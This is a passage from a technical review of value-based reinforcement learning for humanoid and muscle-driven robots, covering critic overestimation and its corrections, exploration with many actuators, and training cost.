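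### How the actor finds the critic's mistakes

The selection effect that inflates the scores of policies trained on a learned reward also inflates a critic's predictions for the actions the actor chooses.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports an experiment that isolates the overestimation caused by taking the maximum of noisy Q-values. The researchers added zero-mean noise to the Q-values used in the targets. The estimates settled above the correct values when each target used the highest noisy value among the available actions, but the noise had little effect when each target used the average over the policy's actions. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the overestimation in a simple problem for ordinary Q-learning, which takes the maximum. The bound rises with the variance of the rewards and the number of actions.

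A robot with continuous commands can't compare all its actions, so actor-critic methods never compute the maximum predicted value exactly. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) treats the actor as an approximation to that maximum. As the actor gets better at finding actions with high predictions, the targets get closer to using the maximum and overestimate more. The actor also chooses $a'$ in the critic's target, so when it picks an overrated action, that action's predicted value enters the targets for earlier states, even if the robot has never tried the action.

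### Taking the minimum of two critics

The most common correction trains two critics from different initial weights and uses the lower prediction in the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(\bar{Q}_1(s',a'),\; \bar{Q}_2(s',a')\big)$$

In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues introduced clipped double Q-learning, which uses the lower of two critics' predictions in the target, as part of TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). If the critics predict 1.9 and 2.5 for the next action $a'$, the target uses 1.9. An upward error then enters the target only if both critics make it. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds a little noise to $a'$, so that a narrow peak in the critics' predictions has less influence on the target. Soft actor-critic also uses the lower prediction, to train both the critics and the actor.

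The cost is underestimation. Tran, Canh and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid TD3*, calculate that if both critics have independent, normally distributed errors with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected error of the minimum is

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \mu - 0.56\,\sigma$$

If $\mu$ is zero and $\sigma$ is 1 at every step, this bias accumulates to about −56 at $\gamma = 0.99$. In practice the two critics learn from the same data, so their errors are similar and the minimum lowers the target less, by only $0.18\,\sigma$ when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. But the minimum also protects less against overestimation when the errors are similar, and it can't correct an error that is identical in both critics.

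Underestimation is usually less harmful than overestimation, because the actor moves away from underrated actions and towards overrated ones. It can still prevent the policy from finding good behaviour that the critics underrate. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) tests this by replacing the minimum of the two critics in soft actor-critic with their mean or maximum. Predicted values rose, and policies with very small actor networks often improved. On a task where a one-legged robot hops, some small actors did better than a full-sized actor trained with the minimum. The best amount of pessimism therefore depends on the actor and the task, but taking the minimum of two critics offers no way to adjust it.

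### Critics that predict a distribution

The same action can lead to different returns, for example when a robot sometimes slips. An ordinary critic predicts only the average return, while a distributional critic predicts how likely different returns are. The algorithm then usually takes the mean of that distribution as $Q$.

A categorical critic uses a fixed grid of possible returns and outputs a probability for each. To build a target, the algorithm multiplies every grid value by $\gamma$ and adds the reward, then spreads each probability over the nearest grid values. Suppose the grid values are whole numbers, the reward is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A possible next return of 2 becomes 2.8, so 80% of its probability goes to 3 and 20% to 2. Training minimises the cross-entropy between this target distribution and the critic's output, as in image classification.

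Kim and colleagues use a categorical critic for the G1 and say that it makes training less sensitive to noisy targets. This kind of critic predicts probabilities over a fixed grid of possible returns. The grid limits runaway errors because no prediction can exceed its highest value, but the critic can still overestimate returns within the grid. The grid's range also has to match the returns, so Kim and colleagues divide each reward by a number that depends on how much the observed returns vary and on the largest return so far.

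A Gaussian critic outputs two numbers, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Training on a sampled target $y$ minimises

$$\log \sigma + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The gradient on the mean is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so a target that is 10 too high moves the mean 100 times less where the critic predicts a standard deviation of 50 than where it predicts 5. This reduces the effect of noisy targets, but it also slows learning wherever returns really do vary. A Gaussian fits some return distributions badly. If a robot has a return of 0 when it falls, which happens half the time, and 100 otherwise, the best fit is centred on 50, a return that never occurs.

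Neither kind of distribution removes overestimation by itself, because the target still contains the critic's own predictions for actions that the actor chose.

### Dropping the highest predictions

Truncated quantile critics (TQC), a method by Kuznetsov and colleagues, uses a distribution of returns to adjust pessimism in small steps. Each of five critics outputs 25 equally likely returns, called atoms. The algorithm sorts all 125 atoms, drops the highest ones, typically 10, and builds the target from the rest.

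Suppose two critics have three atoms each. The first predicts 1.7, 1.9 and 2.1, and the second predicts 1.8, 3.9 and 4.5. The mean of all six is 2.65, and it falls to about 1.88 when the two highest are dropped. Both dropped atoms came from the second critic, so a critic whose predictions are far too high has less influence on the target. The actor's objective uses the mean of all the atoms, because the critics have already learned from truncated targets and truncating again would lower the values a second time.

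Dropping 10 of 125 atoms is a much milder correction than taking a minimum. If all the atoms have independent, normally distributed errors, dropping 10 lowers the target by $0.16\,\sigma$, according to Tran and colleagues. But the spread of the atoms also reflects real differences in outcome, so truncation penalizes an action whose return depends on chance, even if the critics predict the distribution of returns perfectly.

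On a simulated humanoid, TQC reached an average score of 9,540, compared with 7,760 for soft actor-critic and 5,400 for TD3. It also had the highest average on the four other bodies that Kuznetsov and colleagues tested. The humanoid task gives 5 points per step for not falling, or about 5,000 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. The remaining score, mostly for running forwards, was therefore about 4,500 for TQC and 2,800 for soft actor-critic. Truncation explains only part of the improvement, because switching to critics that predict quantiles helped on the humanoid even without it, and using more critics helped further. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) uses truncation in a different algorithm and reports much worse performance without it.

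With five critics, TQC took 36.8 seconds per 1,000 training steps on the humanoid, compared with 10.7 for soft actor-critic. Most of the increase came from using larger networks and more of them. Soft actor-critic took 16.5 seconds with critics of the same size as TQC's, and TQC took 17.4 with two critics.

The number of atoms to drop also needs tuning. Dropping none worked best for HalfCheetah, five per critic for a one-legged hopper, and two per critic for the other bodies. Finding the best number requires several complete training runs, which are practical in a simulator but often not on a physical robot.

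### Calibrating critics against real returns

Dorka and colleagues set the number of dropped atoms automatically, using returns that the policy has recently obtained. Their method, adaptively calibrated critics (ACC), changes a parameter $\beta$ after at least 1,000 steps:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \sum_t \big[R(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$R$ is the discounted return that followed a recorded state and action, $Q$ is the critic's prediction for them, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The sum covers roughly the last 5,000 steps. The algorithm lowers $\beta$ and drops more atoms if predictions exceed returns, and drops fewer if they are too low.

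The individual returns are noisy, but $\beta$ changes slowly enough to average out much of the noise. On six simulated bodies, ACC performed as well as TQC with the best fixed setting for each body. The number of atoms ACC dropped differed between bodies and changed during training, so no single setting would have matched it. When Dorka and colleagues increased the number of critic updates per step, ACC improved on all six bodies, while TD3 and soft actor-critic improved on some and got worse on others.

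ACC applies the same correction to every state and action. If a critic overrates lunges by 5 and underrates ordinary steps by 5, and the recent data contains equal numbers of both, the errors cancel and ACC changes nothing. ACC also can't detect an overrated action that the robot has not yet tried, because it relies on observed returns.

### Larger ensembles

Another option is to train more critics, but the minimum of their predictions tends to get lower as their number grows. With independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest of ten predictions is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low, compared with 0.56 for the lower of two. REDQ (randomised ensembled double Q-learning), an earlier method, therefore trains ten critics but takes the minimum of only two, chosen at random for each update. Its actor uses the mean of all ten.

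Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, replace the minimum with a formula whose pessimism training can adjust:

$$\mu + \kappa\,\delta$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean prediction, $\delta$ is the average difference between pairs of critics, and $\kappa$ is a learned number. Predictions of 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5 have a mean of 2.2 and an average difference of 0.4, so $\kappa = -0.5$ gives 2.0. The critics' targets and the actor each have their own $\kappa$. In most runs, $\kappa$ became negative for the targets and stayed near zero or became positive for the actor. Pessimistic targets limit the errors that spread between states, while a neutral or optimistic actor still tries actions on which the critics disagree.

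The table shows final scores after 300,000 steps with ten critics and 20 updates per step. The last three tasks have a maximum score of 1,000.

| Task | Minimum of all ten | REDQ | Adaptive aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 1 | 4,828 | 4,744 |
| Humanoid | 5,341 | 5,404 | 5,376 |
| Hopper-stand | 0 | 109 | 935 |
| Humanoid-walk | 2 | 454 | 484 |
| Humanoid-run | 1 | 131 | 144 |

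Taking the minimum of all ten critics failed on four of these tasks, which fits the idea that it makes the targets far too low, although the scores don't measure this bias. On the Humanoid task all three methods scored slightly above 5,000, roughly what a robot gets for staying upright for the whole episode, so this task hardly distinguishes between them. Adaptive aggregation did better than REDQ on most of the study's 14 tasks, but usually by small margins.

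Ten critics with 20 updates each require 200 network updates per step of experience, compared with two in ordinary soft actor-critic. The theoretical case for large ensembles also rests on the assumption that the critics' errors are independent. Werge and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly false, since all the critics learn from the same replay buffer. Their method adjusts $\kappa$ by comparing targets with the critics' current predictions, not with observed returns as ACC does, so an error that all the critics share could go uncorrected.

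### Comparing predictions with returns

To measure a critic's accuracy, researchers record its prediction for a state and action, let the policy continue, and calculate the discounted return that follows. A single return depends heavily on chance, but the average of 100 returns has a tenth of the spread. Repeating the measurement from exactly the same state requires a simulator, because a physical robot cannot be reset that precisely. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) obtains its reference values by running the simulator for the full length of an episode and adding up the true rewards.

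A recorded return also omits any rewards that would come after the recording ends. Many simulated tasks stop after 1,000 steps, but critics usually learn to predict returns as if the robot would carry on. Dorka and colleagues therefore leave out the last 100 steps of such episodes. But 100 steps before the end, 37% of the return's total weight at $\gamma = 0.99$ still lies beyond the recording, so an accurate critic would appear to overestimate there if the rewards are positive. This affects all the methods they compare, so it matters less for their finding that ACC had a smaller average error than TQC with any of the fixed settings.

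The critics in soft actor-critic predict the reward plus a bonus for randomness. If researchers compare these predictions with returns that contain only the reward, part of the difference comes from the bonus and is not an error.

### Value networks in PPO

PPO's value network can also fit its training targets well and still be inaccurate. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation. In both, the target was the previous network's prediction plus an estimate of how much better or worse the policy had done than predicted. The networks predicted these targets with a small error on data held out from training, but on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, their predictions were about 50% away from the true values.

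The inaccurate networks were still very useful, because even a rough prediction removes some of the noise when PPO uses an action's return to estimate how good the action was. Policies trained without a value network earned just over a tenth as much reward. Ilyas and colleagues also fitted a much more accurate network to 5 million recorded steps of the current policy, and it removed far more noise than the ordinary one.

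These experiments used about 2,000 steps per update, while the PPO run on the G1 described earlier used about 24,600, so the 50% figure may not apply to current humanoid training. But in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) also found that value networks fit actual returns poorly. They tested randomly altered copies of the network and kept better ones, which led to policies with higher returns.

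Engineers often monitor a value network by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the targets that the network predicts. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) shows how this measure can be misleading, although its experiments train language models rather than robots. With bootstrapped targets, the explained variance quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable. The targets were easy to predict because they contained the network's own earlier predictions. Training the network on the final reward instead made the policy's training more stable.

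### Measured errors on harder tasks

The largest reported errors in off-policy critics occur on bodies with many joints. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) measures the value error of TD-MPC2, a method that plans with a learned model and a value network. Overestimation was acceptable on simple bodies but extremely large on complex ones, where the predictions did not get closer to the true values during training. One of the worst cases was a running task for the two-handed H1 humanoid, which takes 61 commands.

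*Dream-MPC* (2026) repeats the measurement on a simulated running dog and finds a smaller error. TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training and underestimated them at the end, so a correction chosen for the beginning of training could make the later error worse. Lower returns went together with larger value errors in this task, but the errors may not have caused the low returns, since a poorly trained system is likely to have both.

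Some studies report predicted values without the returns the policy earned. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) compares methods by their average target values on a four-legged body and interprets the order as the order of their overestimation. DDPG, an older method with a single critic and no correction for overestimation, had the highest average, followed by TD3, soft actor-critic and TQC. But a high prediction is an error only if the policy's return is lower, so this is weaker evidence than comparing predictions with returns.

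In measurements on robot arms, critics have both overestimated and underestimated values. Tran and colleagues trained a simulated six-joint arm to handle objects whose positions and masses changed in every episode. Critics based on TD3 mostly had errors near zero or underestimated slightly. Critics based on TQC and ACC overestimated substantially, although the paper's theory predicted mild underestimation for them. They attribute the difference to randomness in these methods' policies, which their theory leaves out. Tran and colleagues also used the same settings for every algorithm, which may have disadvantaged methods that need tuning.

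*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examines attempts on a physical robot in which a person took over to correct a mistake and the task then succeeded. The existing method, HIL-SERL, overestimated the value of the poor actions before the correction, because the critic passed the reward for success back to them. The proposed method, PACT, lowers the values of those actions. Its average error ranged from −0.042 on a pressing task to −0.152 on assembly. The measurement includes only successful attempts, so the measured returns are higher than the same actions would earn on average. HIL-SERL's true overestimation is therefore probably larger than measured, and part of PACT's apparent underestimation may come from this selection.

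A smaller error doesn't guarantee a better policy. *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (2026) compares five methods, including its own, GeZo-SAC, on four simulated bodies. GeZo-SAC almost never overestimated returns, but on three of the bodies its predictions were mostly far too low, and further from the actual returns than any other method's. It still earned the highest return on the four-legged body and the second-highest on the humanoid, where TQC overestimated more often and earned more. An equal error for all actions would explain these high returns, since it wouldn't change how the actions rank. On Walker2d, however, several other methods had smaller errors and higher returns.

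## What changes when there are many actuators

Bodies with many joints produced the largest value errors in the previous section, but they also differ from simple bodies in ways other than the number of commands. When a body has more actuators, recorded data covers a smaller share of the possible actions, so the critic has to score more actions that are unlike its training data. Exploration may also suffer, because adding independent noise to every command may produce little useful movement. The experiments on these effects use hand-written rewards and, with few exceptions, simulated bodies.

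### Thin data and unfamiliar actions

Suppose the data evenly covers the middle 90% of each command's range. With six commands, it covers 53% of all possible actions. The share falls to 4.7% for the 29 commands of a G1, 0.16% for 61 commands, and about one part in $10^{32}$ for 700 muscles. A controller doesn't need most possible actions, because walking uses only a small part of what a body can do. Low coverage causes errors only when training moves the policy towards actions that the data lacks.

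The policy doesn't have to move far for this to happen. Suppose the recorded commands in some state vary independently, each around its own mean, and an update shifts the policy's mean for every command by half a standard deviation. Each command still looks ordinary on its own. To compare whole actions, divide how often the policy takes an action by how often the data contains it. This ratio is the product of the ratios for the individual commands, so it grows quickly with their number. Averaged over the policy's actions, it is 4.5 for six commands, about 1,400 for 29 and about 4 million for 61.

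This calculation shows that more commands can expose a critic to unfamiliar actions, but few studies have measured this directly. *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang et al., 2026) states that critics face unfamiliar actions more often as the action space grows, but doesn't measure how often. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.58 for the critic's gradient on a four-legged body with eight commands and 0.82 on HalfCheetah, which has six. The two bodies also differ in many other ways, and the paper presents the link to dimension only as a hypothesis.

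### Noise that cancels out

The effect on exploration is easier to demonstrate. Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022), in *DEP-RL*, consider a joint whose single motor is replaced by $n$ weaker ones with the same total strength. If each command has noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of commands has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the joint's torque is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\,\sigma^2$$

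If the noise is independent across actuators, $\rho$ is zero and only the first term remains. The torque from 100 actuators then varies a tenth as much as the torque from one, because most of the noise cancels. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the variance never falls below half its original value, no matter how many actuators there are. Stronger noise increases the variation only until the actuators reach their limits. Muscles also respond to commands with a lag, so noise that changes at every step partly cancels over time.

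Schumacher and colleagues tested the effect of adding commands on a simulated arm with two joints. They split its two commands into as many as 600 and averaged them before they reached the arm, so that only the number of commands changed. As this number grew, independent noise moved the hand through less of its range. So did noise that was correlated over time but independent between commands, even though they tuned each kind of noise for each number of commands.

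They then trained MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation), an off-policy actor-critic method, to control a six-muscle version of the arm. MPO's success fell sharply as they added commands, but with a better way to explore, it learned well even with 600 commands. The critic had to score 600-dimensional actions in both cases, so poor exploration was probably the main cause of failure on this arm. The critic's task was unusually easy, though, because only the average of each group of commands affected the movement.

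### Joints in a chain

Wei and colleagues argue that exploration also vanishes in a body with one motor per joint. Their example is a flat chain of length $L$ made of $n$ equal links. If every angle has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, they calculate that the position of the chain's end point has variance $\sigma^2L^2/n$, so a chain with more joints would explore less.

The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that a small change in one angle moves the end point in proportion to the length of a single link. This holds if each angle is measured from a fixed direction, such as the horizontal, because turning one link then leaves the directions of the others unchanged. The $n$ links each contribute $\sigma^2L^2/n^2$, for a total of $\sigma^2L^2/n$.

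A motor at a joint does something different. It changes the angle between two neighbouring links, and everything beyond the joint swings with it. In a straight chain, the first joint swings the full length $L$, while the last swings only $L/n$. For small noise, the variance of the end point is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2L^2\,(n+1)(2n+1)}{6n} \approx \frac{n\,\sigma^2L^2}{3}$$

The standard deviation of the end point grows with the number of joints. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the end point's standard deviation rises from $0.10L$ with one joint to $0.20L$ with ten. Under the assumption in the appendix, it would instead fall to $0.03L$.

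The variance eventually stops growing as joints are added, because the noise adds up along the chain until the links point in all directions and their movements cancel. The variance peaks at about 400 joints with noise of 0.1 radians, and at about 13 with 0.5 radians. A G1's arm has seven joints, which is below both peaks.

There is therefore good evidence that vanishing exploration is a problem for muscles that share a joint, but it is a doubtful explanation for failures of humanoids with one motor per joint. Independent noise does move those robots. They more likely fail because the movement is uncoordinated and makes them fall over.

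### Which muscle earned the reward

Redundant actuators also make it harder for the critic to determine which command affected the result. If 100 equally strong muscles drive a joint and receive independent noise, each muscle explains 1% of the variance in torque, so its correlation with the torque is 0.1. Distinguishing a correlation that weak from chance takes roughly 400 steps, compared with a handful for a single motor.

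Correlated noise moves the joint further but can make it even harder to tell how much each muscle contributed. If two muscles always receive the same command, the data contains only their combined effect, and a critic could attribute all of it to one of them. This error does no harm while the policy uses both muscles together, but once an update changes the command to only one, the critic's prediction may be wrong.

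Designers can add an effort term to the reward so that the critic assigns different values to muscle patterns that produce the same movement. For walking, Wei and colleagues use a term that penalizes the total force of the actuators.

### Letting the critic choose the direction

Wei and colleagues propose Q-guided flow exploration (QFLEX), which replaces undirected noise with changes that raise the critic's prediction. It works in four steps:

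1. A Gaussian policy, a network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each command, proposes an action $a^{(0)}$.
2. During training, the algorithm moves this proposal up the gradient of $Q$ in 20 steps, which gives an improved action $a^{(1)}$.
3. A second network learns to reproduce the change. Its input is the state, a point on the straight line from $a^{(0)}$ to $a^{(1)}$, and how far along the line that point lies. Its training target is the difference $a^{(1)} - a^{(0)}$.
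4. To act, the controller draws a new proposal and uses the second network to move it in 20 small steps. This learned movement is the flow. The resulting experience goes into the replay buffer.

Each gradient step in the second stage is

$$a \leftarrow a + \min\!\left(\eta,\; \frac{2\sqrt{n}}{\lVert\nabla_a Q\rVert}\right)\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

where $n$ is the number of commands and $\eta$ is 0.01. The second term in the minimum caps the length of a step at $2\sqrt{n}$, the distance between opposite corners of the action space. For 700 muscles this is 53, whereas changing every command by 0.1 covers a distance of only 2.6. The cap prevents runaway steps, but it is far too loose to keep actions close to the data.

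The gradient helps because it coordinates the muscles. Suppose 100 equal muscles all bend the same joint. The gradient raises all 100 commands, and raising each by 0.1 changes the torque ten times as much as adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. In tests on an 80-muscle pair of legs, QFLEX's exploratory actions were strongly correlated between strands of the same muscle, such as the gluteus maximus, although the algorithm was not given these groupings.

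QFLEX learned faster than every alternative on six smaller tasks with humanoids, a muscle-driven hand, the pair of legs and an ostrich. On MS-Human-700, the 700-muscle body, it learned walking much faster than three earlier methods designed for muscles, averaged over five runs. Performance dropped considerably when Wei and colleagues replaced the flow with Gaussian noise, so much of the gain came from the directed exploration. They also trained the body to run and perform a ballet sequence with spins on one foot. Their hand-written rewards for these skills compare the body with a motion-capture recording at every step, which makes the right coordination much easier to discover than a reward for speed alone would.

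On the walking task, total muscle activation was 14% lower than with CrossQ, the strongest method that explores with Gaussian noise. Training the pair of legs took 53 minutes, compared with 29 for soft actor-critic, because of the extra networks and gradient steps.

QFLEX depends more than ordinary methods on the critic's gradient being right. An ordinary actor also learns from this gradient, but it is a single network that has to fit many states over many updates, which smooths out some of the errors. QFLEX follows the current gradient separately for each action. Wei and colleagues prove that this never lowers $Q$ if the steps are small enough, but for a learned critic the proof covers only predicted returns. They also report that the flow's actions usually had a higher $Q$ than the Gaussian proposals, especially on muscle-driven bodies. The same critic supplied both the gradient and the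 score, so this is not evidence that the actions earned more reward.

*Shape Your Body* (2026) uses a frozen critic's gradient to search for better robot body designs. The critic was accurate on average across the designs it was trained on, but the search found combinations of parameters whose value the critic overestimated. When the researchers scaled up the design changes the search had found, the robots' returns eventually collapsed while the predicted values stayed high. The critic's separate outputs began to disagree well before the collapse, so this disagreement could serve as a warning.

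That experiment changed body shapes rather than commands, and its critic could not learn from the failures. QFLEX tries its actions during training, so a result worse than the critic predicted lowers its prediction. The high returns in QFLEX's tests suggest that these corrections were fast enough in those cases.

### Moving noise from one joint to another

FastDSAC, the method of Xue and colleagues, keeps random noise but distributes it unevenly. It is a version of soft actor-critic for training on many simulated robots at once. For each command $i$, the actor outputs a score $l_i$ in addition to the usual mean and standard deviation. A formula converts the scores into weights:

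$$w_i = n\,\frac{e^{l_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/\tau}}$$

The algorithm multiplies each command's standard deviation by its weight. The weights always average 1, so more noise for one command means less for others. With four commands, scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, and $\tau = 1$, the first weight is 2.84 and the others are 0.39. If every standard deviation starts at 0.2, the first becomes 0.57 and the others become 0.08.

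An ordinary soft actor-critic policy can already learn a different noise level for each command, so the weights may mainly make an uneven distribution easier to learn. Removing them reduced final returns in tests on 12 tasks. The noise in different joints is still independent, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge, so the method can't explore movements that require several joints to change together.

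Xue and colleagues also keep more randomness overall. Soft actor-critic usually adjusts its noise towards a target entropy (a measure of randomness) equal to minus the number of commands, which would be −61 for the H1 humanoid with hands. FastDSAC uses a target of 0 instead. In a basketball task, some runs with the usual target got stuck at a return of about 300.

The main tests cover 25 HumanoidBench tasks with 61 commands. FastDSAC's final return, averaged over five runs, was 1.8 times that of FastTD3 in basketball and 3.5 times in a difficult balancing task. The abstract reports these as gains of 180% and 350%, which would mean 2.8 and 4.5 times. The other tasks had only three runs each, and the two methods performed similarly on some of them, such as climbing stairs. Xue and colleagues took FastTD3's scores from its original paper.

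In the basketball task, the robot has to catch an incoming ball and throw it into a basket. FastDSAC learned to let the ball rebound from the robot's torso instead of catching it. Around the moment of impact, the noise weights for the legs, torso and right arm fell almost to zero, while the weight for a joint in the left thumb reached about 8. The thumb therefore moved randomly, while the joints needed for balance moved almost without noise. This policy scored about 1,030. With a FastTD3 policy, the robot reached for the ball with its hands and fell over, scoring about 500.

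If the designers care only about where the ball goes, the rebound is a good solution. If they want a robot that can catch, it counts as reward hacking and shows that the reward omits part of the task.

Xue and colleagues also compared their Gaussian critic with a categorical one, using the same weighted noise for both. The Gaussian critic led to higher returns on all nine tasks and about twice the return on the difficult balancing task. They conclude that it estimates values more accurately, but higher returns are only indirect evidence of this, and neither the main text nor the appendices compare predicted returns with obtained ones.

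The categorical critic's grid of returns is another possible explanation. Xue and colleagues took the grid's range from FastTD3. When they varied the range in basketball, the results changed substantially, and a narrower grid did best. Choosing a range for each task might have closed part of the gap.

They also argue that the Gaussian critic limits errors on unfamiliar actions, because a large predicted standard deviation makes the critic's updates smaller. But that standard deviation describes how much returns vary, not how uncertain the predicted mean is. For an action unlike the training data, the standard deviation can be as wrong as the mean.

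### Fewer commands or better coordination

A smaller action space would reduce all three problems. When Zuo and colleagues first trained the 700-muscle body, policies that controlled every muscle directly learned very little, and the body often collapsed under earlier algorithms. The muscle groups and learned coordinates described earlier made walking possible, but the team also had to constrain most of the joints in the torso.

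*DynSyn* (2024) derives the groups from how the body moves and lets the policy adjust them to the current state. The method learned faster than competing methods on several muscle-driven bodies, and the same groups worked for different tasks. *DynSyn* acknowledges that the method finds only one of the many muscle combinations that could control the body. A policy restricted this way may be unable to stiffen a joint or take load off a single muscle.

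Wei and colleagues apply this objection to dimension reduction in general, and also to Lattice and DEP-RL. But those two methods change how the policy explores, and the trained policy can still command each muscle separately.

*Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces Lattice, which adds noise inside the policy network rather than to its outputs, so muscles that depend on the same internal signal receive correlated noise. If an elbow has three flexors and three extensors of equal strength, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each muscle gives a torque with a standard deviation of 2.4. If the noise instead always moves the flexors together and the extensors by the same amount in the opposite direction, the standard deviation is 6. The network has to learn this pattern before its internal noise can produce it, so the benefit is probably smaller at the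 start of training.

DEP-RL gets coordination from a separate controller, called differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), which ignores the reward. It computes commands from muscle lengths $s$:

$$a = \tanh(\kappa\,C s + h)$$

Here $\kappa$ is a constant. The matrix $C$ starts at zero and continually adapts to correlations between current changes in muscle length and those a moment earlier. Muscles that tend to move together soon receive coordinated commands. The term $h$ gradually counteracts sustained commands, so the joints don't stay at their limits. DEP produces large movements within seconds. During training, it takes over from the policy at random for short periods, and the policy learns from the resulting data.

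On a 50-muscle arm, adding DEP raised MPO's average success during training from 50% to 72%. In a hopping task, MPO alone never earned reward. With DEP, four of five policies learned to hop. The fifth raised a leg above its shoulders, which lifted its centre of mass over the height the reward required. Better exploration therefore also led to a policy that exploited a flaw in the reward. On a running ostrich with 120 muscles, the average return rose only from 4,064 to 4,432, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

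*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a 416-muscle human body. The table gives average success rates for policies trained separately on each of 22 tasks.

| Tasks | DynSyn | DEP-RL | Soft actor-critic | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance and posture (6) | 57% | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| Locomotion (6) | 81% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Terrain and objects (10) | 31% | 51% | 3% | 7% |
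| All tasks | 52% | 48% | 13% | 3% |
| Tasks with any success | 16 | 22 | 4 | 1 |

Both specialised methods did far better than standard ones. DynSyn, which groups muscles, worked best for locomotion, where muscles repeat similar patterns, while DEP-RL succeeded at least occasionally on every task. These results are consistent with grouping speeding up learning but limiting flexibility, although other differences between the methods could also explain the results in the table.

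In a smaller experiment, Ou and colleagues compressed the 416 commands with a network trained on an expert controller's actions. A policy with 128 compressed commands learned better than one with all 416, but performance declined with 64, 32 or 16. Some reduction can therefore help, at least when a working controller already exists to train the compression network. Ou and colleagues did not test QFLEX, so only its developers have provided evidence that it outperforms these methods.

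## Sample efficiency and training time of value-based methods

A controller can learn from little experience and still take a long time to train, because learning more from each step takes more computation. Researchers therefore report both sample efficiency, measured in steps of experience, and wall-clock time, measured in hours on particular hardware. The main humanoid results come from training in simulators with hand-written rewards, although several teams then ran the trained policies on physical robots.

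### Steps of experience and hours of computing

Training time has two main parts:

$$\text{time} \approx \frac{\text{steps}}{\text{simulated steps per second}} + \text{updates} \times \text{seconds per update}$$

An off-policy method that needs less experience than PPO may save training time only when simulation is slow, because it spends more time on updates. Suppose PPO needs 200 million steps and spends 200 seconds on updates, while an off-policy method needs 50 million steps and 100,000 updates of 0.02 seconds each. At 100,000 simulator steps per second, PPO finishes in 37 minutes and the off-policy method in 42. If rough terrain slows the simulator to 20,000 steps per second, PPO takes 170 minutes and the off-policy method 75.

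The number of robots simulated in parallel also affects training time. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares PPO on 2,048 parallel simulations with soft actor-critic and TD-MPC2 in their default configurations. PPO often reached high returns in fewer hours, although it needed more steps. Part of this time advantage comes from parallel simulation, which off-policy methods can also use.

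A physical robot cannot run faster than real time. At 50 steps per second, 50 million steps would take one robot 11.6 days of continuous operation, and 200 million would take 46 days. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends on-policy learning when simulated data is easy to generate and describes off-policy learning as often preferable on real robots.

### Why PPO discards its data

PPO's update assumes that the current policy chose the actions in the data. If an older policy chose them, the algorithm can correct for this by weighting each step by $\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$, but when a robot has many commands, a few steps get almost all the weight. If the two policies' means differ by half a standard deviation in each of a G1's 29 commands, a batch of 196,608 old steps is only about as useful as 140 new ones. Kim and colleagues consider this correction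 impractical for robots with many commands.

PPO therefore goes through each batch a few times while the policy is still close to the one that collected it, then discards it. An off-policy critic doesn't need importance weights, because the recorded reward and next state in its target don't depend on which policy chose the action. But the critic may overrate the current policy's actions when they are unlike the stored ones, as described earlier.

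The update-to-data ratio, the number of training updates per new step, is the usual measure of reuse. It can mislead because it ignores how many steps each update processes. Multiplying the ratio by the batch size gives the average number of times that training uses each step:

| Method | New steps | Updates | Batch size | Uses per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on legged robots | 196,608 | 20 | 49,152 | 5 |
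| Soft actor-critic on the same robots | 196,608 | 200 | 8,192 | 8.3 |
| FlashSAC, 1,024 simulated robots | 1,024 | 2 | 2,048 | 4 |
| FlashSAC, one simulated robot | 1 | 1 | 512 | 512 |
| FastTD3, 128 simulated robots, 2 updates | 128 | 2 | 32,768 | 512 |

By this count, FlashSAC with 1,024 robots uses each step slightly less often than PPO does. But its buffer lets each update mix recent steps with much older ones, which PPO cannot do.

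### FastTD3

Seo and colleagues built FastTD3 by adapting TD3 to parallel simulation. They took most of its components from Parallel Q-Learning, a 2023 method that ran simulation and training as separate processes. FastTD3 does not separate them, which makes the program much simpler.

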